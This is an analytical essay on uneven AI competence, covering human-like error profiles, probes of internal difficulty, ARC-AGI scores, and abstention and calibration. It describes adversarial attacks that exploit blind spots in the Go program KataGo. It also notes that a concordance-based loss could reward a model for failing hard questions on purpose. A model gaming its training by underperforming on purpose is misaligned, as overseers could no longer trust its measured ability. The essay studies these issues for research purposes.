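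The people were fairly consistent with one another in their errors, and the networks were even more so on all three kinds of picture. Between people and networks, however, κ was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. Networks that were better at recognising ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors on the line drawings. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary one. These networks are now old, and nobody had trained them to make human-like errors, but the experiment shows that higher accuracy and a brain-like design did not produce such errors by themselves.

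Error consistency is a stricter standard than difficulty concordance, and possibly a worse target for training. In the earlier example, a person and a system both solve every easy task, but the person fails 40 of the 100 hard ones and the system fails 20. Their error consistency (κ) is 0.15 if the system's failures on the hard tasks are unrelated to the person's, and 0.62 if the system fails only where the person does. The system's difficulty profile is the same in both cases. If the system instead spreads its 20 errors evenly over easy and hard tasks, κ is 0. Training for a high κ would therefore push a model to copy its user's mistakes, which goes beyond making its failures predictable.

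### Difficulty inside the model

A loss based on human difficulty will be easier to use if a model already has an internal record of what people find hard. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used *linear probes* to look for such a record in 60 models. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a question from the numbers inside a model after it has read the question but before it answers. The researchers trained and tested each probe on 500 problems from one set, repeatedly holding back a fifth of them for testing.

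On problems from an American mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty as measured by human performance. Even a very small model, with half a billion parameters, reached 0.82. The best result on competitive programming problems was 0.81. On school arithmetic problems, where difficulty was measured by language models' performance, it was only 0.58.

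In that comparison, the arithmetic problems are much easier and also have a different kind of label. Probes have less to distinguish when all the problems are fairly easy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this by using both kinds of label on the same competition problems. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. The gap between the two also widened when models did more reasoning. A model's internal state seems to hold better information about what people find hard than about what the model itself will get wrong. This is surprising because Li and colleagues found that models rated difficulty for students badly when asked directly. The questions were different, but asking a model is probably a poor way to find out what it has encoded.

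Lugoloobi and Russell then used the probe to steer one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 500 mathematics problems. The probe defines a direction in the model's internal numbers from "easy" to "hard", and steering means pushing the model along that direction as it writes, to change its behaviour. Pushing it towards "easy" improved its accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, while pushing it towards "hard" mostly lowered its accuracy on medium and hard problems.

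This result is weaker than it sounds. Steering towards "easy" made answers shorter and more likely to include code, so much of the gain may have come from stopping the model from rambling. In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it runs out of space, while the steered one writes some code and finishes. Nothing in the experiment made errors concentrate on the problems that people find hard. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) derives a similar direction from olympiad problems labelled by difficulty, so the direction is probably not specific to one data set.

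The most useful result for training comes from Lugoloobi and Russell, who used reinforcement learning to reward the same small model for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. During this training, probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while probes for model-derived difficulty got worse across the early and middle layers, by up to half. Checkpoints with better probes for human difficulty also tended to have higher accuracy, even after allowing for how long the model had trained. This was a single training run, so the pattern could partly be luck. If it holds, developers could keep using human difficulty labels throughout training, whereas difficulty scores taken from models would go out of date as the model improved.

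### Skills that training leaves behind

Researchers disagree about whether training a model on hard problems, without any special loss, is enough to stop it making easy mistakes. Some have found that hard examples do help with easier ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this with finer levels of difficulty. For six sets of questions, they estimated each question's difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models, using the kind of formula that designers of school tests use. The probability that a model answers correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. They sorted each set into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

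Training at one difficulty level helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and training sometimes made performance worse. On one set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on the easy ones than before training. The results were similar for seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, though not for every set of questions. On school arithmetic, gains carried over between levels moderately well for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

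However, each level held little data. The smallest set had 756 questions, so its models trained on about 76 at a time, which is very different from how a large developer trains a model. Still, the findings do not support the hope that work on hard problems will also eliminate mistakes on easy ones.

Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models and found that it had little to do with the usual measures of difficulty for people. Most of the correlations were weak, and their direction could change between datasets. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.28 on a broad test of academic knowledge. These measures, which included school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps, only approximate how many people actually fail. But if the mismatch is real, questions that are easy for people are scattered across all ten levels.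 To remove surprising errors, a developer would have to find those questions and train on them, rather than on the level that is easiest for models.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies why training on a demanding task can leave simpler abilities weak. Tsiokos built a small game in which every correct answer is known. A network sees a board of four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots, and must predict the probabilities for the next board's category. These probabilities depend on the total weight in slot 1 and on a switch that earlier boards turned on or off. The totals in the other four slots never matter.

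Before training, a probe could read each slot's total from the network's internal numbers on about a quarter to a third of boards. After training, it could read the slot 1 total on 97–98% of boards, but each of the other totals on only 5–10%. A more flexible probe found a milder drop, from about 60% to 38%, so the network had not simply discarded the other totals. When Tsiokos changed the game so that the reward depended on all five totals, a probe could read all five on 88–95% of boards.

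Even in slot 1, the network made serious mistakes on particular boards, although its average error was more than thirty times smaller than the study's pass mark. In three networks that Tsiokos examined board by board, nearly all the misread boards had totals close to the cutoffs between categories. These errors would surprise someone who can add, because a total just above a cutoff is no harder to work out than one far from it.

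Tsiokos also found that further training can destroy a skill. He took a component that computed all five totals perfectly and kept training it, but rewarded only prediction. After a single update, it was right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 test boards in three runs. When he also kept rewarding correct totals, the component was still almost perfect at the end of training.

Rewarding the simpler skill was not always enough, though. Networks that also learned to output the totals made more prediction errors than those trained on prediction alone when the outputs did not feed into the prediction. Feeding them in reduced these errors by a factor of 1.3 to 17. This suggests that developers of language models may need to keep easy tasks in training permanently, and that a model may have a skill but not use it where it is needed. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters and learned one artificial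 game, so the results offer a plausible mechanism for jaggedness in large models but don't show that it operates there.

### Human-like profiles without special training

A model's errors can also come to resemble people's as a side effect of greater ability, and then stop resembling them. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' error rates with those of a nationwide cohort of people. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating its error rate to the human error rate. A slope of 1 means that the model's error rate rises one percentage point for each percentage point rise in the human error rate, and a slope of 0 means that the model's error rate does not change with human difficulty.

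When the researchers turned on reasoning in Qwen3-VL-2B, a weak model, its slope rose from 0.44 to 0.88. Frontier models had human-like slopes without reasoning, but with it their slopes fell below 0.4 and their error rates dropped below people's across the whole range. In the researchers' terms, reasoning moved weak models into a "human-aligned" group and strong models out of it.

A user should not want a model from the human-like group. The group's lines have a slope of about 1 but start higher than people's, so a model in it might fail 15% of questions that only 5% of people fail. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the line crosses zero at a human failure rate of more than 20%, so it predicts no errors on questions that fewer than 20% of people fail. A straight line cannot rule out a few errors on easy questions, which are the most harmful kind. But a loss that rewarded a slope near 1 would push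 a strong model towards the behaviour of a weaker one.

Size alone does not seem to bring difficulty for models closer to difficulty for people. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* tested models on spelling puzzles with results from 10,000 human solvers each. For four Qwen models of different sizes, the correlation between human difficulty and the model's misses was between 0.28 and 0.30. It was 0.42 for Claude Haiku and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, but the developers of these two models do not publish enough about their training to explain the higher correlations.

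### Why a direct test is difficult

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a current language model on difficulty concordance and then measures where its errors fall. One obstacle is the lack of difficulty labels. Zhou and colleagues could score additions and anagrams by their features, but no such formula exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. Researchers could use ratings by models, which Li and colleagues found unreliable, or stand-ins such as length and school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found do not consistently agree with one another. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) measures how hard a task is for people by how much human annotators disagree. These data are easy to collect, but annotators also disagree about easy questions that have more than one reasonable answer.

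Probes may be the most promising source of difficulty labels. If 500 labelled problems are enough to train a good probe, a developer could label a small sample by testing people and use the probe to estimate the rest. So far this has worked within sets of competition problems, where difficulty is fairly well defined, but it would also have to work for emails, spreadsheets and medical questions.

People also differ in what they find hard. In METR's data, outside contractors took far longer to change a program than its maintainers did. Drug interactions are easy for a pharmacist but baffling for most patients, so errors that a patient would expect may look absurd to the pharmacist. A developer could train for the average user or adapt the model to each user's expertise, but adapting it would require far more labels.

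A more serious problem is that a model can score well on concordance by getting worse. In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. The concordance column uses the same measure as the earlier comparison of the sloping and stepped systems. The last column shows a simpler penalty of 10 points for each error on an easy question and 1 point for each error on a hard one.

| Model | Easy errors | Hard errors | Concordance | Weighted penalty |
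|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 | 68% | 30 |
| Easy errors repaired | 0 | 10 | 76% | 10 |
| Worse on hard questions | 2 | 60 | 84% | 80 |

The model with the best concordance score gave up 50 right answers and fixed no errors. Training readily finds such shortcuts, since failing on purpose is much easier than removing the last two errors on easy questions. The weighted penalty ranks the three models sensibly because it never rewards an error. It also drops concordance and rewards only accuracy, with extra weight on the questions people find easy. Even this could reduce ability on hard questions somewhat, if the model's limited capacity went to the easy ones.

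Easy errors are also hard to train away because they are rare. A model that fails one easy question in a hundred gives only one wrong answer to learn from for every 99 right ones. Some recent methods make this worse. Lugoloobi and Russell describe approaches that speed up reinforcement learning by choosing problems on which the model's success varies most. For a problem with success rate *p*, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so a problem the model solves half the time gets about 25 times the priority of one it solves 99% of the time. The rarity of easy errors would also make it slow to check whether a new loss had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the easy error rate from 1% to 0.5%, an experimenter would need roughly 4,700 easy questions for each model. Each question would have to be new to the models and come with reliable evidence that people find it easy.

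## Failures of systems that outperform people

Even if developers managed to train today's easy errors away, they might have to do it again for every more capable model. Some critics go further and argue that systems that outperform people will always fail in unexpected places. Their argument combines three claims:

- AI systems learn differently from people and run on different hardware, so different tasks are hard for them.
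- Once systems can do things that no person can, human difficulty no longer helps to predict their errors, because all of those tasks are too hard for people.
- Developers repair the failures that people foresee, so the failures that remain are the ones nobody foresaw.

Any of these could be true without the others, and none of them implies that unexpected failures will be common.

### Go programs with a blind spot

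A clear example of a surprising failure in a superhuman system comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The new program trained only against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit KataGo but remained bad at Go in general. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

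Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go system KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the program learned to lure KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent, which learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. Most amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

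People can carry out the same attack. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. The retrained KataGo coped well with the original attacker, but newly trained attackers still beat it. One won 91% of its games against KataGo playing with a moderate amount of lookahead, using an attack unrelated to rings that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The developers added examples of that to the training games too. Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo examined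 more than 65,000 positions per move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against an attacker and the attacker against KataGo, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attackers it had trained with. A new attacker, which took less than 5% as much computing power to train, still won 81% of its games at a moderate amount of lookahead. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use, but the ring attack still worked.

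*Beyond the Board* (2024), the same group's summary of the work, reports that new attacks on the defended versions of KataGo took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended one. Some also became much less effective when KataGo looked further ahead. But all of these failures were on positions that people handle easily.

Ordinary opponents would probably seldom produce these positions by accident, so measuring KataGo's reliability on ordinary games would reveal hardly any such blunders. But KataGo used to lose nearly every game against players who knew the trick. The failure rate of a system like this therefore depends on who chooses the tasks.

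### A different order of difficulty

The Go results support the claim that a system's training affects which problems are hard for it. Tseng and colleagues tried the transformer partly to find out whether the network's design had caused the ring weakness, and they ruled that out when the attack beat the transformer too. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with its own strength and habits, so it may not explore the positions it misjudges. The original attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without any extra training, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

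If training is the main cause, the difference between brains and computer chips does not determine which tasks are hard for a system, and developers have some influence over which ones are. Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so their order of difficulty may be closer to ours than KataGo's is. The rank correlation of 0.52 between people and models on text-processing tasks, described earlier, suggests that the two orders overlap considerably but are far from matching.

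Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026) that people learn by seeking out information and acting on the world, and that they care about the consequences, whereas a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Mollick makes a narrower point in One Useful Thing, that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. A new employee who mishandles one client's invoices will probably get the next batch right, while a model may repeat the mistake every time unless someone reminds it.

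A different order of difficulty affects which tasks a system fails, but does not determine how many. If a task's difficulty for the system is unrelated to its difficulty for people, the system fails tasks that people find easy at the same rate as all others. At a 5% failure rate, it fails one easy task in 20, which is a serious problem for its users. At a rate of one in 10,000, each error on an easy task is just as baffling, but most users will rarely see one.

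### Tasks that are too hard for everyone

If difficulty means the share of people who fail, the claim that human difficulty stops being informative is true almost by definition. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems in mathematics and solves 300. Everyone who has tried these problems has failed, so all 1,000 have the same human difficulty, which cannot separate the 300 from the 700. The simple measure of concordance used earlier counts ties as half, so it would be 50% whichever problems a system solved.

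Mathematicians could still say which unsolved problems they expect to be hardest, and their opinions might predict something. But only a few specialists can form such opinions, and nobody can check them against human results until someone solves the problems.

People who ask about a field they do not know already face a similar problem. If you know no pharmacology, every question about drug interactions is too hard for you, so you cannot use your own sense of difficulty to decide which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. Pharmacists still find some of these questions harder than others, so a system with a human-like difficulty profile could help you if it also showed you how hard pharmacists find the question. When a question is beyond all human ability, there are no experts whose results could be used this way.

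However, this claim applies only to tasks beyond human ability, and the errors that surprise people most are on tasks people can do. A system can far outperform people on some tasks and do worse than them on others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, when OpenAI found that it scored badly on a set of simple puzzle games. Human difficulty is still meaningful for those games.

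So a human-like profile still makes sense as a goal for superhuman systems, as long as it covers only the tasks people can do. If a system almost never failed those tasks, people would have a very large safe operating region, and they would know that everything beyond it needed another kind of check, such as a formal proof that a computer can verify. The best evidence on whether developers can get that far comes from the series of tests that includes those puzzle games.

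### Puzzles that people can solve

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs its ARC-AGI tests to be "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how one grid in each pair turns into the other. The puzzles do not rely on specialist knowledge, so a system cannot solve them just by having read more than people have.

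ARC Prize (2025) reported that when the second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

Many of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks described as "easy for humans" are moderately hard when difficulty is measured by human success rates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two of them solved it. That shows that people can solve every task, but not that most people would. The best models now do considerably better on these tasks than the typical person did.

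ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of grids. Players get no instructions, rules or goals, so they have to explore to learn how each game works and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that people can solve every game. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26%.

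Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low for a few months and then rose fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed. In ARC Prize's table, newer models also score close to 100%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%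 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores are probably comparable with the 99.9% and not with the 62.7%.

In July, OpenAI had found a gap similar to the one between the harnesses, when enabling two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. On one game, no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. Someone watching the model fail might have concluded that it could not explore or plan, when part of the problem was that the software discarded its reasoning along the way. More reasoning did not always help either. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting. A user could not have predicted these results from knowing how hard the games were for people.

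Astra's results also show that a system can work quite differently from people and still succeed where they do. It tracked the games in its own compact code, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. Using the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The comparison slightly favors people, because the median covers only players who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games.

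Known gaps have been closing, and increasingly fast. ARC-AGI-2 scores took about 16 months to rise from single digits to over 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 scores took less than six months to rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the stricter harness. Whenever one gap closes, somebody finds another, but this pattern supports less than it seems to. ARC Prize searches for tasks that models fail and publishes a test when it has found enough of them. Like Narayanan's examples of Moravec's paradox, the tests show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. If one puzzle in a million were hard for AI, a determined designer could still fill a test with them.

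Designers seem to have to search further each time for tasks that people find easy but AI systems fail. The first two ARC-AGI tests used still pictures, and the third needed hundreds of handmade games. ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and open-ended innovation, which most people would not find easy either. But it points out that ARC-AGI-3 is narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A near-perfect score on the games therefore does not show how often the same models fail on easy tasks in an office or a hospital.

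The gap has also closed for only some models. In the same table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The harness may explain part of the difference, but success on one kind of puzzle did not guarantee success on the other. People who use smaller or cheaper models may run into failures that the leading developers have already fixed in theirs.

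### What is left after repairs

The ARC-AGI record supports the first half of the claim about repairs, since developers do seem to fix the failures they know about. Mollick explains this with the historian Thomas Hughes's idea of a "reverse salient", a single problem that holds back a whole system. Once a weakness becomes the obvious obstacle, AI companies concentrate on it and may fix it suddenly, as Mollick thinks they did with mathematics. Users' knowledge of what a model is bad at can therefore go out of date quickly, but this mostly just wastes their time, because they keep checking answers that no longer need it.

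The failures that remain in a system that outperforms people can be ones its developers know about but have not managed to fix. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring attack, which KataGo's developers knew about and were training against. The variations looked much alike to people, who could defend against one as easily as another, but KataGo's training against one did not carry over smoothly to the next. Users can prepare for a known failure like this, since it is easy to teach even a novice how to avoid losing the ring. The two-stone trick, by contrast, was new, and it fits the claim that the remaining failures are ones nobody foresaw.

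Repairs can also reduce a system's errors while making a larger share of them surprising. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 tasks, 900 of kinds that people foresee and 100 of kinds they don't. Developers then remove 95% of the foreseen errors and none of the others, leaving 45 foreseen and 100 unforeseen errors. The total falls by about 85%, but the unforeseen share rises from 10% to 69%. A critic could truthfully say that most of the system's errors are now unpredictable, even though the system is more reliable than before.

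If users already checked for the foreseen errors and caught all of them, the repairs save them work, but 100 errors still go undetected. If they did not check, undetected errors fall from 1,000 to 145. If the repairs lead users to trust the system with riskier tasks, the same 100 errors could do more harm than before.

The claim about repairs overlooks that developers could also reduce unforeseen errors without identifying them, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. But greater capability alone did not prevent such errors in Go, since KataGo was already far better than any person when Wang and colleagues found the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect higher average ability and simple defences to be enough.

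### Whether jaggedness will last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect AI ability to stay uneven. The first is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, and planning an event or choosing a business strategy has no comparable check. Another is that some jobs depend on information that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in code, but one of Toner's colleagues manages grants through several awkward websites with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

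She also thinks models will be harder to use where somebody is trying to make them fail, as in military work or on the open web, than among scientists who all want the right answer. Some work is also physical or depends on physical experience. Her husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI system without hands-on experience could advise him as well as an older colleague could over a video call.

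Most of these weaknesses would not surprise anyone. A manager can see that a job depends on phone calls, personal contacts or physical presence, and can choose not to give it to an AI system. Such jaggedness could last for decades without causing the problem that a human-like difficulty profile is supposed to solve. Hostile settings are the exception, because attackers look for failures that the system's owner has not thought of, as the Go researchers did.

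Toner acknowledges that some people disagree with her because they think AI systems will fix whatever they are still bad at once they can do AI research, and she says they might be right. Pueyo's prediction that jaggedness will stop mattering rests on the assumption that human ability is more or less fixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the prediction some support. It finds that where AI systems have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below the experts' level to at least matching it in one to two years. Claims about lasting human advantages can also become outdated quickly. The paper described people's advantage on ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable ones in July 2026, the same month that GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it.

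Mollick replies to Pueyo that small weaknesses can matter a great deal. He describes a project in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical evidence. He estimates that this would have taken about 12 years of human work. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. He says these limits caused less than 1% of the errors, and a person still had to deal with them. This is a good argument that people will keep having work to do. It is less relevant to unexpected failures, because anyone who knows how such reviews work could have predicted that a model without email could not request unpublished data.

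Mitchell is more concerned with failures that people would not predict, which she writes "have not gone away" as the systems have progressed. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Changes like this made every model they tested perform substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the example does not show how the latest ones behave, although red herrings still hurt performance in the 2026 economics exam described earlier. Mitchell also warns that high benchmark scores have been a poor guide to performance in real use, which is a reason not to treat the ARC-AGI scores as proof that failures on easy tasks are nearly over.

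Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the prediction that some unexpected failures will remain with the prediction that they will stay frequent. The evidence for the first is strong. Even though Go has simple rules, KataGo still had such failures after more than a year of targeted training. The second is much less certain, and on several tests these failures have clearly become less frequent. Frontier models went from under 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness, and they now do addition almost perfectly.

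A system that fails less often per task can still fail more often in total if people use it more. Suppose a system fails one easy task in 1,000 and people give it a million easy tasks a day. It makes 1,000 such errors a day. A better version fails one in 10,000, and people trust it enough to give it 20 million a day. It makes 2,000 errors a day, although its error rate is a tenth of what it was. An individual deciding whether to check an answer should care about the rate, but a regulator, or a company that is liable for the damage, has to care about the total as well.

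A very low failure rate on ordinary tasks offers little assurance when people are trying to make a system fail, because an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games by exploiting a single weakness.

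## Abstention, confidence and learned predictors of failure

A system that fails in unexpected places can still be safe to use if it marks the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Users can then check those answers, or give the tasks to someone else, and accept the rest without knowing in advance which tasks the system is likely to fail.

### Declining the doubtful answers

The simplest way to make a system abstain is to give each answer a confidence score and withhold any answer that scores below a threshold. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next in a text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. On an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the score. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask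 the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong, and its errors are unrelated to human difficulty, like those of system B at the beginning. At a certain threshold, it declines 8 of the 10 tasks it would get wrong and 9 of the 90 it would get right. It then answers 83 tasks and gets 2 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. Abstention avoids 8 errors without anyone having to guess which tasks are hard, whereas the user of system B who checked the 20 hardest-looking answers caught only about two.

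Moving the threshold trades coverage against errors. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Wrong answers declined | Right answers declined | Coverage | Error rate on answered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 10% |
| Low | 4 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 94% | 6.4% |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 83% | 2.4% |
| High | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 51% | 2.0% |

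Raising the threshold from medium to high removes one error but loses 31 right answers. A system can avoid errors altogether and still be almost useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes one that consists of a calculator and a fixed list of questions with known answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The quality of this trade for the user depends on *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Discrimination is 50% for a score that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is calculated in the same way as the simple measure of concordance used earlier, with confidence in place of human difficulty, so the two can be compared directly. The next table shows how the model in the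 example would perform at different levels of discrimination if it declined 10% of the tasks it would get right. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Wrong answers declined | Error rate on answered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 9.2% |
| 75% | 37% | 7.2% |
| 85% | 57% | 5.0% |
| 93% | 80% | 2.4% |

The worked example therefore needs discrimination of about 93%, but most of the measurements described below fall between 70% and 88%.

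Somebody also has to do the declined tasks. Suppose they go to the reviewer from the earlier example, who solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Since the model's abstentions are unrelated to human difficulty, about half of the 17 declined tasks are easy, and the reviewer solves about ten of the 17. That makes 91 right answers in total, hardly more than the 90 the model would have produced alone. The user benefits because two errors go unnoticed instead of ten, provided the reviewer can tell that the other seven tasks remain unsolved.

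### What a wrong answer should cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

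The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Answering with 90% confidence gains 0.6 points on average, and answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

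Under this rule, the model in the worked example scores 90 − 30 = 60 points if it answers everything and 81 − 6 = 75 if it declines the 17 doubtful tasks. At *t* = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, the two policies score almost the same, 80 and 79. At *t* = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, answering everything scores 0 and declining scores 63. Someone collecting party ideas and a pharmacist checking a dose should therefore want different behaviour from the same model.

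Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which is the same as setting *t* to 0. On such a test, the model in the example scores 90 by answering every question and 81 by declining some. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong. They think this is one reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, since developers compete on these scores. Some human exams, including several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

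They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks developers already care about, and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. With an unstated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one will each score best at some thresholds, and developers will argue about which threshold is fair. One model can in principle be the best at every threshold if the instructions state it, because the model can adjust how readily it answers.

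Models do not yet seem to adjust very well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, on 1,000 questions that it could decline. Without a stated threshold, the model was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was 38.6%. By the rule above, that would be sensible only if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, less than a right one earns. With a stated threshold, the model's confidence had too little influence on its decisions. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold.

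### Training models to report their doubts

Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration comes naturally when a model is first trained to predict text, because the loss falls whenever the model's probabilities move closer to the real frequencies. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration at this stage, and note that later training can damage it.

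Several groups have tried to restore calibration with a different reward. One method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes this method's reward as similar to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* = *p*. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

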